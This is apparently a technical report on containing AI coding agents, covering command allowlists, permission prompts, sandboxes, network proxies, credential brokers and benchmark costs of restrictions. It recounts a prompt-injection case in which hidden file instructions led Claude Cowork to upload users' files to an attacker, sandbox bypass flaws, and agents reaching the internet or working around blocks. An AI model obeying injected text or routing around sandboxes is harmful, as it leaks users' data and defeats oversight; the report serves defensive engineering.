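3. Some values become known only when the command runs, such as the contents of a variable. ShellPlan fills them in and checks the affected parts again.
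4. It starts the approved programs directly, with exactly the arguments in the plan. No shell interprets the text a second time, and ShellPlan never loosens the sandbox.

ShellPlan lists what is permitted, so forgetting an entry causes an unnecessary question, whereas forgetting an entry in a denylist can let a harmful command through. Omissions from ShellPlan's permissions are also much easier to find, because developers will complain about the questions.

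In the main experiment, ten models each attempted nine attack tasks and ten benign ones. Of the 90 attacks, none succeeded under ShellPlan, six succeeded under a judge model, and 62 succeeded when the agents ran unguarded. With only 90 attempts, the true success rate under ShellPlan for attacks like these could still be as high as about 4%. ShellPlan took about a millisecond per task, while the judge took six seconds.

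Agents completed fewer benign tasks under ShellPlan, 74 of 100 compared with 93 unguarded. Four smaller models accounted for most of the drop, falling from 33 of 40 tasks to 18. The six frontier models completed 56 of 60, including all 36 of their standard development tasks. Their four failures were all on tasks designed to use shell features ShellPlan doesn't support. Commands that ShellPlan referred for approval failed because nobody was available to approve them. In a real team, approval prompts would have let agents complete some of the lost tasks, but would have interrupted developers.

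ShellPlan could cause many interruptions. Li also replayed recorded agent runs on real repositories. In one collection, ShellPlan admitted 75% of the steps that only read files. In another, it admitted none of 108, because every command began by changing to the project's folder, which ShellPlan doesn't yet support. Li expects this support to be straightforward to add, but the result shows how much the number of interruptions depends on an agent's habits.

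ShellPlan has a more fundamental limit: it can't predict what an interpreter will do with a script. Under policies that developers write themselves, it refers interpreters to a person. A policy can permit a test runner, but ShellPlan's guarantee doesn't cover the project code that the runner executes. For the agent that fixes auth.ts, ShellPlan could therefore make reading files and git history much safer, but not running the tests. It is a good solution to the problem of two interpretations, and suppliers should consider adopting something like it, along with a sandbox for the tests.

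### What a 93% approval rate means

Traditionally, the user decides whether to run a command that matches neither list. Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts and paid less attention to each one as they saw more prompts. Its August 2026 article puts the approval rate at 97%. Chen and Lin conclude from the 93% figure that users tend to approve anything without thinking, and that the list of commands requiring approval therefore works much like an allowlist.

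The approval rate alone can't support that conclusion, because it doesn't distinguish harmless requests from harmful ones. Suppose a developer sees 1,000 prompts, two of which are dangerous, and approves 930. The 70 refusals might include both dangerous commands or neither. A reviewer who caught both and refused nothing else would have approved 998. Most requests in ordinary development are probably routine, as Anthropic says, so careful and careless users alike would be expected to approve most of them.

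Indirect evidence suggests that users don't always read permission prompts carefully. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval but only 3% of individual permission requests, which shows that they do push back when something seems worth reading. But a plan involves many choices a developer may reasonably disagree with, so some of the difference would exist even if users read every prompt.

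To measure how often people miss harmful commands, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks in a prepared environment without telling them which behaviour it was studying. In each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Automatic mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

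This is much stronger evidence than the 93%, though it comes from the supplier's own study, published to justify making automatic mode the default. The testers weren't using their own computers or code and had little to lose, so developers at work may be more careful. People who saw more than 50 prompts may also have differed from those who saw only a few. But real developers would have to be several times more attentive than the testers for prompts to be a reliable defence.

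### Why prompts are hard to answer well

Approval prompts often contain too little information for even an attentive user to make a good decision. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval prompts in actual products show only the raw command on a single line. The user then has to infer the command's effect from its text, the same difficulty that limits denylists. If the command runs a script, that text may not show what the script does.

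*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging users' files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, users had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt was uninformative, so some evidently involved both. The reports cover only cases where something went wrong, so they can't show how often prompts prevented damage, but they suggest that many people turn prompts off rather than answer them badly. Consistent with this, Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed.

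Clicking "don't ask again" is a milder way to avoid the prompts, but it adds an allow rule that may last much longer than the task. Claude Code now offers this option only when the prompt can show everything the new rule would permit. This restriction is sensible, but users still have to read what they are accepting.

Users can't always tell whether an agent is respecting a refusal. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, one interviewee refused several requests, then saw the agent continue with a different approach and couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the intended limit. The study also notes that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust.

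Teams should therefore not judge whether their approval prompts work by the approval rate. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) uses better measures. It compares user-written rules, individual approvals and automated review by how many excessive actions each method blocks, how many required actions the agent completes, and how much of the user's time the method takes.

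### What lists are good for

Lists work best against accidents. An agent that has misunderstood a request has no reason to avoid the list and will normally write the command in its usual form. Chen and Lin instead assume an adversary who knows the whole denylist and controls which commands the agent proposes, so we can learn little from the 69.0–98.6% figures about how well lists prevent accidents. In one case from Anthropic's internal incident log, an agent deleted branches from a shared repository after misinterpreting an instruction. A deny rule for that command would probably have stopped it, even if the rule missed other ways to delete a branch.

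An agent may look for another way to do what was refused, so the rule should also include an alternative. Codex rules can include a justification, which Codex may show when it rejects a command, and OpenAI suggests naming the alternative there. For example, the justification for a rule against pushing to the main branch could suggest pushing to a review branch instead.

Allow rules reduce the number of prompts, which should leave people more attention for the remaining ones. They are best suited to frequent, specific commands whose effects are easy to predict, such as showing the status of a repository. For unattended work, Claude Code has a mode that refuses any command it would otherwise have asked about. This is a better default than approving everything, unless the allowlist lets an interpreter run with any arguments.

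Lists also record what a team intended. Developers can store the rules with the project's code, so that colleagues can see who added an exception and when. Codex rules can include examples of commands that should and shouldn't match, and Codex checks these whenever it loads the rules. If developers also write down the reason for a rule, the next person can see what it was meant to prevent and whether that requires a stronger control. For example, if the rule exists because an upload could publish the company's source code, the agent shouldn't have a credential that can upload it.

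## Setting limits on files, network and credentials

A sandbox, unlike a command gate, limits what a command can do once it is running. One sandbox rule can make a file unreadable to every program, because programs have to open files through the operating system. A denylist would have to include every program that can read the file.

Programs have to go through the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open a file or a network connection. The kernel checks each request against the limits on the process that made it, and a sandboxed process passes its limits on to any process it starts. When the agent runs `npm test`, the gate checks only that command, but the sandbox also limits every program the command starts.

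University of Vermont guidance on Claude Code distinguishes permission rules, which the harness checks inside its own process, from the sandbox, which the kernel enforces. An instruction in a project file is weaker than either. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (Soldani, 2026) classes such instructions as advisory, and permission rules, sandboxes and operating-system isolation as enforced.

The gate is still useful because a sandbox can't restrict actions by their purpose. If a sandbox lets a process connect to the company's git server, it allows uploads to both the review branch and the main branch.

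### File rules

Whoever sets up a sandbox has to decide separately which files commands may read and which they may write. Write access is easier to decide because a coding agent rarely needs to write outside the project folder and a temporary folder. Even inside the project, the agent should not be able to write to git's hooks folder or similar paths, since programs outside the sandbox may later run what it wrote there.

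Reading is harder to limit, because a build uses libraries and settings from all over the machine. According to Anthropic's current documentation, a sandboxed command in Claude Code can read most files on the machine by default, including SSH keys and cloud credentials. It also inherits Claude Code's environment variables, including any secrets in them. The default file rules therefore stop a hostile command from changing the developer's other files but not from reading them.

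An administrator can block particular credential files, but Anthropic supplies no built-in list of them, and a hand-written denylist will probably have gaps. It is safer to block the developer's whole home folder and then allow access to the project folder inside it. Claude Code allows this because a rule for a narrower path overrides one for a broader path.

File rules must also account for links, which are entries in one folder that point to a file or folder elsewhere. Anthropic warns that a sandbox must follow a link before checking the path, because a link inside an approved folder can lead outside it.

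### Network rules

When an agent needs the network, the usual design removes every direct route and leaves one connection to a proxy, a program that forwards requests. On Linux, Claude Code runs the command in a separate network space with no outside connection. On macOS, the operating system by default blocks every connection except the one to the proxy. The proxy runs outside the sandbox and checks the host name in each request against the allowed domains.

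A program that ignores the proxy settings can't connect, so a hostile program can't escape the check just by ignoring them. This restriction is a nuisance for teams whose tests use a database, because most database drivers ignore the proxy settings.

Local addresses need their own rule because services on a developer's machine often accept requests from that machine without a login, and they may have access that the sandboxed command lacks. Claude Code's proxy refuses a connection if an allowed hostname resolves only to the machine itself or to the address where cloud servers collect their credentials. It does connect to allowed hostnames on the company's internal network, whereas OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* says Codex blocks such connections by default.

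When a command in Claude Code contacts a domain that isn't on the allowed list, the developer gets a prompt in manual use. If the developer has bypassed permission checks, Claude Code allows the connection unless a stricter setting is on. Anyone who runs an agent unattended should turn on that setting, because otherwise the domain list doesn't limit where commands can connect.

File and network limits also depend on each other. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains that without network limits, a compromised agent could send out the developer's SSH keys, and without file limits, it could escape the sandbox and gain network access.

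### Process rights

A process with administrator rights may be able to change the limits placed on it. Anthropic's deployment guide therefore suggests running the agent as an ordinary user and preventing its processes from gaining further privileges. It also suggests capping memory and the number of processes, so that a runaway command can't bring down the machine. A filter can block kernel functions that the work doesn't need. Docker's default filter blocks about 44 kernel functions.

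A sandboxed process can also do harm by getting a program outside the sandbox to act for it. For example, Docker accepts instructions through a local connection called a socket, and Anthropic warns that a command with access to this socket effectively has access to the host machine. Docker doesn't work inside Claude Code's sandbox, so a team may want to allow access to the socket. If the tests need containers, it is better to give the agent a virtual machine with its own copy of Docker.

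### What three products do by default

Claude Code's sandbox is off by default, while Codex's and Cursor's are on. The table compares the documented defaults for shell commands on a developer's own machine. It is based on Cursor's *sandbox.json reference* and *Terminal* pages and the OpenAI and Anthropic documentation already mentioned.

| Default | Claude Code | Codex | Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|
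| Sandbox | Off | On | On |
| Writing | Project and a temporary folder | Project and temporary folders | Project and temporary folders |
| Reading | Most of the machine | Apparently most of the machine, unless a custom profile narrows it | The whole file system |
| Network | No domains approved at first; the permission mode decides about the rest | Off | Off; once enabled, a built-in list of common development sites |
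| Git's own folder | Hooks and configuration protected | Entirely read-only | Hooks, configuration and one attributes file protected |
| Windows | Only through the Windows Subsystem for Linux | Own Windows sandbox, or the Windows Subsystem for Linux | Only through the Windows Subsystem for Linux |

Codex has the strictest rule for git, but that presumably means the agent can't commit its work without leaving the sandbox. All three have permissive defaults for reading files, so a team that relies on any of them should assume that a hostile command can see the developer's credentials.

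The products also behave differently when the sandbox doesn't work. If a required component is missing, Claude Code by default runs commands without the sandbox. Administrators can prevent it from starting in that case, and any organisation that relies on the sandbox should do so. On macOS, according to OpenAI, Codex doesn't run a command if the system can't enforce the chosen policy.

As the section on git hooks explained, Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands. Anthropic's current documentation also lists mods, plugins that run their own code inside Claude Code, as running outside the sandbox. If an administrator blocks a credentials file only in the sandbox settings, shell commands can't read it, but Claude Code's built-in reading tool still can.

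Some shell commands run outside the sandbox too. If the sandbox causes a command to fail, Claude may retry it without the sandbox, and Anthropic notes that an allow rule matching the command also approves the retry. Many users have allow rules for interpreters, as described in the previous section, so Python code could run outside the sandbox without a prompt. In Cursor, commands on the allowlist skip the sandbox from the start. An allow rule can therefore remove the file and network limits as well as the prompt.

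Organisations can turn off Claude Code's unsandboxed retries. They can also run the whole Claude Code process inside a container or virtual machine, which puts the file tools, hooks and tool servers behind the same boundary as the shell. Anthropic says the shell sandbox alone isn't enough for fully unattended work.

### Three ways to contain an agent

Anthropic uses three different designs, depending on where the agent works and who supervises it.

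**A temporary container on a server.** In the claude.ai chat product, Claude runs code on Anthropic's servers, in a container whose files last only for the session. The user's computer is never exposed, so the security problem is to protect Anthropic's own infrastructure and keep customers apart. Ordinary containers share the host's kernel, so a kernel flaw could let code out. Anthropic adds gVisor, which intercepts requests to the kernel and handles most of them itself.

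This protection makes the agent less capable, because it has no lasting workspace and can't reach the files on the user's machine. A hostile command in the container can still damage or misuse whatever the user has uploaded to the session. gVisor can also slow programs down. Anthropic's deployment guide reports almost no slowdown for pure computation, but programs that constantly open and close files can run 10 to 200 times slower. Installing JavaScript packages involves many small files, so a team should time its own builds before adopting gVisor for coding work.

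**A sandbox on the developer's machine.** Claude Code needs the developer's files and tools, so it can't run in an empty container on someone else's server. At launch, it could read without approval but needed approval to write, run shell commands or access the network. Within weeks, users were tiring of the prompts. Anthropic then added an operating-system sandbox, and permission prompts fell by 84%.

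At that rate, a developer who used to see 100 prompts would see 16. The figure measures interruptions, not how much harm the sandbox prevented or whether people read the remaining prompts more carefully. They might, since Anthropic's testers refused dangerous commands more often early in a session than after 50 prompts. Developers see fewer prompts only if they choose the mode that runs sandboxed commands without asking. In the other mode, Claude Code still applies its usual permission rules.

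This design starts quickly and adds little overhead, but it relies on the developer to judge requests to leave the sandbox. A process outside the sandbox decides for each command whether to apply the limits, and persuasive hostile text or a careless click can get a command exempted. Inside the sandbox, a hostile command can still damage the project and, under the default rules, read most of the files on the machine.

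**A virtual machine on the user's desktop.** Claude Cowork is for office work, and many of its users can't read shell commands, so Anthropic didn't want its safety to depend on their approvals. Cowork runs code in a virtual machine with its own kernel and file system. The machine contains the folder the user selected and Claude's own settings folder, while the user's credentials stay outside it in the computer's password store. Users can share a folder as read-only, as fully writable, or as writable without deletion. The last option suits anyone who mainly fears losing files.

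Two of the six mechanisms that isolate the virtual machine operate outside its kernel, so they would keep working even if the agent gained full administrator control inside the machine. A hostile command can still damage the shared folder, and any connectors the user adds extend what the agent can reach.

The main drawbacks of a virtual machine are startup time and reliability. Cowork originally ran both the agent's loop and the code it executed inside the virtual machine, so no outside process had the authority to grant exceptions. But whenever the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork stopped working. Anthropic then moved the loop outside and kept code execution inside. Virtual machines also hide activity from a company's security software, which the section on monitoring discusses.

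Firecracker, a stripped-down system for running virtual machines, can start one in under 125 milliseconds, so startup time need not rule them out for coding. A virtual machine is usually worth the extra setup for a coding agent that works unattended or opens unfamiliar projects. The local sandbox may be enough when a developer watches the agent work in a trusted project, provided the sandbox blocks access to the home folder.

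### A worked example

Suppose a company gives the agent fixing auth.ts a disposable virtual machine. It contains a fresh clone of the project, Node.js, npm and git, but no credentials or personal files. The harness also runs inside the machine. The machine can contact only two domains: an internal mirror that offers only approved packages, and the service that runs the model. A proxy outside the machine adds the key for the model service to each request, so the key never enters the machine.

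Suppose a malicious package has got through the mirror's checks and runs while the agent is testing its fix. The malware looks for a GitHub token and finds none. It tries to contact its owner's server, but the proxy blocks the connection. It can still write to the project, because the agent needs write access to do its work.

The hostile command could still:

- delete or corrupt any file in the clone, including its copy of the git history
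- change the source code, tests or build files so that harmful code runs later on somebody else's machine
- make the tests pass without a real fix
- read the project's source code and any secrets that someone left in it
- use up computing time, or run up charges by sending requests to the model
- misuse any function that the two allowed services offer, or attack flaws in them.

As long as the boundary holds, it couldn't reach:

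- the developer's SSH keys, cloud credentials, browser data or other projects
- the company's databases and internal services, apart from the mirror
- the shared repository, or the company's accounts for publishing packages
- any outside server except the model service
- programs running on the host machine.

The damage to files is mostly recoverable because the shared server still has the project and its history. The company loses only the work that exists nowhere else, which is a good reason to copy commits out often. The altered source code is more worrying because somebody may merge it. On a laptop with default read access, the same malware could also read the developer's tokens, and only the network rules would prevent it from sending them to the attacker.

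A project may also contain its own credentials. Anthropic's deployment guide lists environment files, package registry settings and private keys among the files to remove before giving an agent even read-only access. In this example, the description "no credentials" would be false if even one environment file were left in the project by mistake.

### What an allowed domain permits

In Claude Cowork, files could be exfiltrated through the model service, which looks like the least risky domain on the list because the agent can't work without it. Willison (2026), in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, credits the discovery to the security company PromptArmor.

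A malicious file in the user's shared folder contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and used the key to upload them to the attacker's account in Anthropic's file storage. The proxy let the request through because Anthropic's domain was on its list of allowed domains. The virtual machine and the domain list both worked as designed but did not prevent the upload.

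The people who wrote the list thought of it as a set of places Claude could safely connect to. Anthropic now regards each entry as granting access to every function available at that domain. In this case, permission to use the model service also allowed Claude to upload files to any customer's account.

Anthropic fixed this with a second proxy inside the virtual machine, which passes a request to Anthropic only if it carries the token issued to that session, and so rejects requests with anybody else's key. The proxy also blocks request settings that would make Anthropic's servers fetch data from another address. The token check has to run inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's. A hostile file might still lead Claude to upload something, but the upload would presumably go to the user's own account, where the attacker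 can't collect it.

The same problem applies to any site where strangers can open accounts. Cursor's built-in list for sandboxes with network access includes GitHub, GitLab, Bitbucket and Google's APIs. These are convenient for installing software, but several also accept uploads. Anthropic warns that allowing a broad domain such as GitHub's can give attackers a way to send stolen data out.

Docker's sandbox supports narrower rules that match the type of request and the path within a site, so a team could allow downloads from a service and refuse uploads. Cursor's rules don't match on the path. Path rules wouldn't have been enough for Cowork if the product needed to upload files, because legitimate and malicious requests would have gone to the same path. The session token was a better check because it identified the account.

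Before allowing a domain, a team should find out whether the service accepts uploads, whose account would receive them, and whether it will fetch other addresses on request. A download-only mirror inside the company is usually easier to assess than a public site. The team could require approval for domains that nobody has assessed, as OpenAI does for unfamiliar domains when it runs Codex internally. OpenAI also allows expected destinations and blocks known unwanted ones.

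### Keeping credentials outside

The agent often needs a credential to be used but doesn't need to hold it. To upload a fix, for example, it needs the git server to accept a commit. A proxy outside the sandbox, sometimes called a credential broker, can hold the real token and add it to approved requests.

Anthropic describes how this works for git in Claude Code's cloud sessions:

1. Git inside the sandbox logs in to the proxy with a credential made for that purpose.
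2. The proxy verifies the credential and examines what git is trying to do, including whether the upload goes to the session's own branch.
3. If the request passes, the proxy attaches the real GitHub token and forwards the request.

Malware that steals the credential inside the sandbox gets only the access the proxy already allows. The company can also replace the real token without changing the agent's environment.

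OpenAI's *Sandbox security* recommends the same arrangement for outside services. It warns that copying a secret from a secure store into the agent's environment, for example as an environment variable, still exposes it to the code the agent runs.

A broker doesn't stop misuse during the session. A hostile command can't copy the GitHub token, but it can still use the proxy to push a harmful commit to the permitted branch. The proxy's rules therefore matter as much as where the token is stored. In the auth.ts example, the company could add a git proxy that accepts pushes only to one review branch, and a person would still have to approve the merge.

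Claude Code can also mask a credential, so that sandboxed commands get a placeholder and the proxy substitutes the real value in requests to approved hosts. The user should name those hosts for each credential. Otherwise, the proxy will send the real value to every allowed domain that receives the placeholder. The proxy has to decrypt the traffic to make the substitution, using a feature that Anthropic still labels experimental. On macOS, Claude Code blocks a masked file completely, so tools that need it to log in stop working in the sandbox.

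In Codex's cloud environments, secrets are available during a setup phase that installs the dependencies. Codex removes them before the agent starts, and the agent works offline by default. This protects the secrets from anything the agent does, but gives less protection against a malicious package, whose install script would run during setup, when both the secrets and the network are available. A team that uses this design should give the setup phase only the credentials it needs to fetch packages.

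If a credential must be inside the sandbox, it should permit one task and expire soon. Cowork gives each session a token with reduced rights, which Anthropic can revoke without affecting the user's own login. A test database should have its own password and contain no customer data. A short lifetime isn't enough on its own, because malware can use a stolen credential within seconds. A token that can publish the company's packages is dangerous for as long as it works, but one that can only read a single test database would do little harm even if it lasted all week.

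### When the boundary fails

Even a perfect sandbox can't prevent harm within the access it grants. Anthropic says that an agent with any network access can leak data it can read, and one with a writable project can alter the code. A sandbox also doesn't keep source code from the model's supplier, because the harness sends the model whatever files the agent reads.

Real sandboxes have flaws as well. In Anthropic's experience, the weakest parts are those a company builds for itself. The virtual machines, gVisor and kernel filters it uses have been dependable, but the Cowork files got out through its custom proxy. This is one company's experience, and Anthropic doesn't report how many attacks each part faced. But skilled attackers have spent years testing widely used components, so a new proxy is unlikely to be as sound.

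Claude Code's sandbox has had several flaws of this kind:

- **An empty domain list.** GitLab's *CVE-2025-66479* (2025) records that the sandbox didn't properly enforce network limits when the policy named no allowed domains. Users who had chosen the strictest setting could therefore have had no network protection. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass* dates the fix to 26 November 2025.
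- **A second network bypass.** ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Patches Claude Code Vulnerability That Could Bypass Sandbox Restrictions* reports that this flaw was present from October 2025 until an update on 31 March 2026. Combined with prompt injection, it could have exposed credentials. Anthropic said it had found and fixed the flaw before the researcher's report, but the release notes didn't mention it.
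- **An unprotected settings file.** GitLab's *CVE-2026-25725* (2026) describes a gap in the Linux sandbox that could let code inside it change Claude Code's own settings and later run with the user's full access. Anthropic has since closed the gap.

The March fix is another reason to install harness updates promptly, since a team that waited for a security notice in the release notes would have missed it.

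A permitted service can have flaws too. In the Hugging Face incident, agents used a separate flaw in the permitted package service to reach the internet after OpenAI had already removed their shared credential from new workloads. Fortune (2026) reports that the service's maker has since fixed the flaw.

The best protection against such failures is a second limit that doesn't depend on the first. OpenAI advises teams that expect DNS attacks to enforce egress rules at a lower level as well as in Codex's proxy. For the auth.ts agent, a firewall outside the virtual machine could allow connections only to the proxy. If a bug made the sandbox treat an empty domain list as permission to connect anywhere, the firewall would still block the traffic. It wouldn't have stopped the Cowork upload, because that request went through the proxy to an approved address.

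## Testing the limits and measuring what they cost

A settings file shows the intended limits, but the machine may not enforce them, as with Claude Code's empty domain list. To find this kind of fault, somebody has to try a forbidden operation and see whether it fails, because rereading the settings won't reveal it.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes what can happen when nobody tests the limits. After the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests and found six in which Claude had reached the internet and broken into real organisations' systems. The prompts told Claude that it had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment. Neither company knew about the access, and the models didn't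 have to escape from anything to use it. One model published a malicious package on PyPI, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour.

The earliest incidents happened in April, and Anthropic found them in late July. The company writes that carefully checking every route to the internet beforehand would have helped reveal the problem sooner. These models were doing hacking exercises without their usual safeguards, but an ordinary team that wrongly believes its sandbox is offline may also take risks it would otherwise avoid, such as leaving the agent unattended or giving it customer data.

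The false statement in the prompt made things worse, because Claude mistook real systems for part of the exercise. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks organisations that test its models with reduced cyber safeguards to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the environment. The same phrasing makes sense for a coding project's standing instructions, since an instruction still applies if the sandbox fails.

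### Checks before the agent starts

Boundary-Bench is an open-source add-on that applies operating-system limits to an existing coding benchmark. Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, describe the checks it runs in every new sandbox before the agent starts:

- Forbidden operations fail.
- Known ways around the limits also fail.
- Permitted operations still work.

If a required check fails, Boundary-Bench discards the sandbox and builds another, and the agent never starts in the faulty one.

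An agent in a sandbox that blocks everything may look for a way around the limits, as OpenAI's spreadsheet agent did. For this reason, Anthropic asks its evaluators to confirm that each challenge is solvable. The check that permitted operations work addresses the same risk, but it is easy to forget because a sandbox that blocks everything looks safe.

The checks also have to run the same way as the agent's commands. In Claude Code, a command that a developer types at the shell prompt usually runs outside the sandbox, so it doesn't test the sandbox's limits. Anthropic tells developers to ask Claude to run the test commands, and to refuse if Claude asks to retry a failed one without the sandbox. Built-in file tools need their own check because the shell sandbox doesn't cover them.

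A startup script in the auth.ts agent's virtual machine could check that a connection to an unapproved address fails and that the agent can't write to git's hooks folder. It could also check that npm can install from the mirror and that the test suite starts. If any result is wrong, the script should stop the session. These checks are quick enough to run at every start, which would also catch a limit that stopped working after a harness update.

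A sandbox can pass every check and still let data out, because the checks cover only what somebody thought to forbid. For example, a test of unapproved domains wouldn't have caught the Claude Cowork upload. Anthropic asks evaluators to also have the model try to escape, under close supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox. Most companies don't need to do this themselves, but they can ask their harness supplier whether it does.

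### Twelve agents under three policies

Davidovich and colleagues used Boundary-Bench to measure how much the limits themselves reduce an agent's usefulness. They work at Accomplish AI, which paid for the study. They tested 12 models, each with one harness, on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1. *Terminal-Bench* (2026) describes the benchmark's tasks as inspired by problems from real workflows. Every pair attempted each task three times under each of three policies:

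- **Open.** The agent runs as administrator and can write anywhere and connect anywhere.
- **Ordinary user.** The agent loses administrator rights, but its network access stays open and the study adds no file limits.
- **Strictest.** The agent also can't regain administrator rights by any of the usual means. It can write only to the project and to temporary, cache and harness folders. It can connect only to a fixed list of 205 domains that developers commonly use, plus the harness supplier's own service.

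Nobody told the agents about the limits, so they found out from ordinary error messages. A team could probably do better by naming the approved package source in the agent's instructions, though the study didn't test this.

Under the strictest policy, every pair solved fewer tasks and cost more. Grok 4.5's success rate fell the least, by 7.1 percentage points, but its model costs rose by far the most, by 167.3%. Claude Sonnet 5 had the largest drop in success, 18.3 points, and GPT-5.6 Luna had the smallest increase in model costs, 16.0%.

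Neither figure alone shows what a team gets for its money. A better measure is the cost per solved task, which also counts the money spent on failures:

cost per solved task = cost of attempting all 89 tasks once ÷ (success rate × 89)

Running Luna without limits on all 89 tasks cost $13.28. It solved 71.9% of them, or about 64, so each solved task cost about $0.21. The table shows the cost per solved task, calculated the same way from the success rates and costs that Davidovich and colleagues report.

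| Model and harness | Success, open → strictest | Cost of 89 tasks | Cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, Codex | 71.9% → 53.9% | $13.28 → $15.41 | $0.21 → $0.32 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, Codex | 79.0% → 63.3% | $24.60 → $30.27 | $0.35 → $0.54 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 83.9% → 74.2% | $45.59 → $58.88 | $0.61 → $0.89 |
| MiniMax M3, Terminus-2 | 59.6% → 44.2% | $19.34 → $26.26 | $0.36 → $0.67 |
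| Qwen3.7 Max, Terminus-2 | 56.9% → 40.4% | $19.82 → $26.63 | $0.39 → $0.74 |
| Kimi K3, Terminus-2 | 72.3% → 54.7% | $24.93 → $36.62 | $0.39 → $0.75 |
| GLM-5.2, Terminus-2 | 73.4% → 55.8% | $30.12 → $39.40 | $0.46 → $0.79 |
| Grok 4.5, Grok Build | 82.0% → 74.9% | $46.20 → $123.49 | $0.63 → $1.85 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Code | 73.4% → 55.1% | $113.89 → $138.21 | $1.74 → $2.82 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Code | 74.9% → 63.3% | $123.44 → $164.23 | $1.85 → $2.92 |
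| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 77.5% → 65.2% | $215.26 → $290.11 | $3.12 → $5.00 |
| Claude Fable 5, Claude Code | 79.0% → 67.8% | $316.44 → $375.30 | $4.50 → $6.22 |

Luna has the lowest cost per solved task under both policies. But under the strictest policy, Sol solved about 18 more tasks than Luna for an extra $43, or roughly $2.40 per additional task, which makes Sol the better value if a developer would otherwise have to do that work. Grok solved about as many tasks as Sol but cost twice as much.

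### Where the losses came from

Removing administrator rights caused most of the drop in success. Averaged over the 12 pairs, success fell from 73.7% to 61.4% when those rights were removed, and then only to 59.4% under the strictest policy. The small second drop may understate the effect of file and network limits. An ordinary user already can't write to most system folders, so the file limits had little left to block. The list of allowed domains was also broad, and success could fall much further for a team that allows only an internal mirror.

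Davidovich and colleagues ran the benchmark's own solutions under the strictest policy to find out which tasks had become impossible. Fifty passed unchanged. For another 32 tasks, the researchers wrote new solutions that obeyed the policy, showing that 82 of the 89 tasks could still be solved. The other seven were impossible because six require changes to protected system folders and one requires a file from Hugging Face, which isn't on the domain list.

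The seven impossible tasks account for much of Grok's extra cost. Subtracting the study's totals for the 82 solvable tasks shows that Grok spent $1.28 on these seven without limits and $47.85 under the strictest policy, or 39% of its total. On the solvable tasks alone, its costs rose 68%, and its cost per solved task rose from $0.67 to $1.16. A spending cap on each task would have prevented much of this waste.

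Success on solvable tasks also fell unevenly. The 32 tasks for which the researchers had to write a new solution account for 83.5% of the additional failures, with average success falling from 70.3% to 54.5%. On tasks where the benchmark's own solution still worked, average success went from 73.8% to 71.8%, which could be chance. A team can therefore predict much of the drop in success under a policy before running any agent, by checking which of its normal build and test procedures still work.

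### How the agents failed

Agents seldom gave up. On the 82 solvable tasks, the strictest policy raised the share of runs that timed out from 12.0% to 16.4% and the share that ended with a wrong solution from 12.8% to 15.5%. Early stops went from 2.4% to 2.7%. A failed run counted as an early stop only if it was among the fastest tenth of runs on that task, so an agent that gave up halfway would count as wrong. More agents could therefore have given up than these figures show, but the rise in timeouts shows that many kept working until time ran out.

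The agents mostly spent the extra time building substitutes for whatever the policy had blocked. Davidovich and colleagues ran Luna 100 times per policy on each of two tasks. Success stayed at about 84% on one task and fell from 90% to 29% on the other, while the median cost roughly tripled on both. In nearly every case, the agent abandoned the blocked route and built its tools from source or found replacement data. Failed runs cost about as much as successful ones.

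Under the strictest policy, about a third of the runs with complete records included at least one blocked operation. Runs that hit the network limit averaged 10.5 blocked connections, compared with 1.4 refusals for runs that hit the limit on administrator rights. Package installers often retry failed downloads automatically, so the higher number of blocked connections doesn't show that agents were determined to get past the limit.

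Some runs failed because of a flaw in the benchmark. One task was to build the database program SQLite. Under the strictest policy, agents could build it only in the project folder, which the original checker didn't inspect, so all 36 attempts failed. With a corrected checker, 80.6% passed. The headline results use the original checkers, so they slightly overstate the losses. Another checker was too lenient. In the task that needed the Hugging Face file, 13 runs passed by submitting the expected number, with no evidence required that the agent had done the calculation. In one of these runs that the researchers describe, the agent never obtained the file and may have reproduced the answer from its training data.

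### How far to trust these figures

Three attempts per task are enough to show that the strictest policy reduced performance, but not to rank the agents reliably. The study gives no confidence intervals for each pair's drop in performance. Four pairs scored up to 1.9 points higher under the strictest policy than with only their administrator rights removed. Since the stricter policy gave them no new abilities, this was probably chance, and other differences of that size could be too.

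The strictest policy changed several restrictions at once, so the study can't separate the losses caused by the domain list from those caused by the file rules. It separates models from harnesses only in one small comparison. Without any limits, Luna solved 71.9% of the tasks in Codex but only 34.5% in Grok Build. That gap is twice as large as any loss from the policies, so a team that changes its harness and sandbox together won't know which one caused a problem. Claude Fable 5's results also include work by Opus 4.8, because Anthropic's safety system passed 29.9% of Fable's requests to that model.

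The results are already becoming outdated. GitHub (2026) added Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon to its Copilot agent in November. According to Terminal-Bench's announcement of version 3.0, many older tasks no longer distinguish between the best models. Newer models may lose less performance under the limits, or they may just be better at building expensive substitutes.

Davidovich and colleagues measured the drawbacks of one policy, but not how much harm the limits prevented. Their strictest policy also lets the agent read every file its account could otherwise read, so on a laptop it wouldn't hide the developer's credentials.

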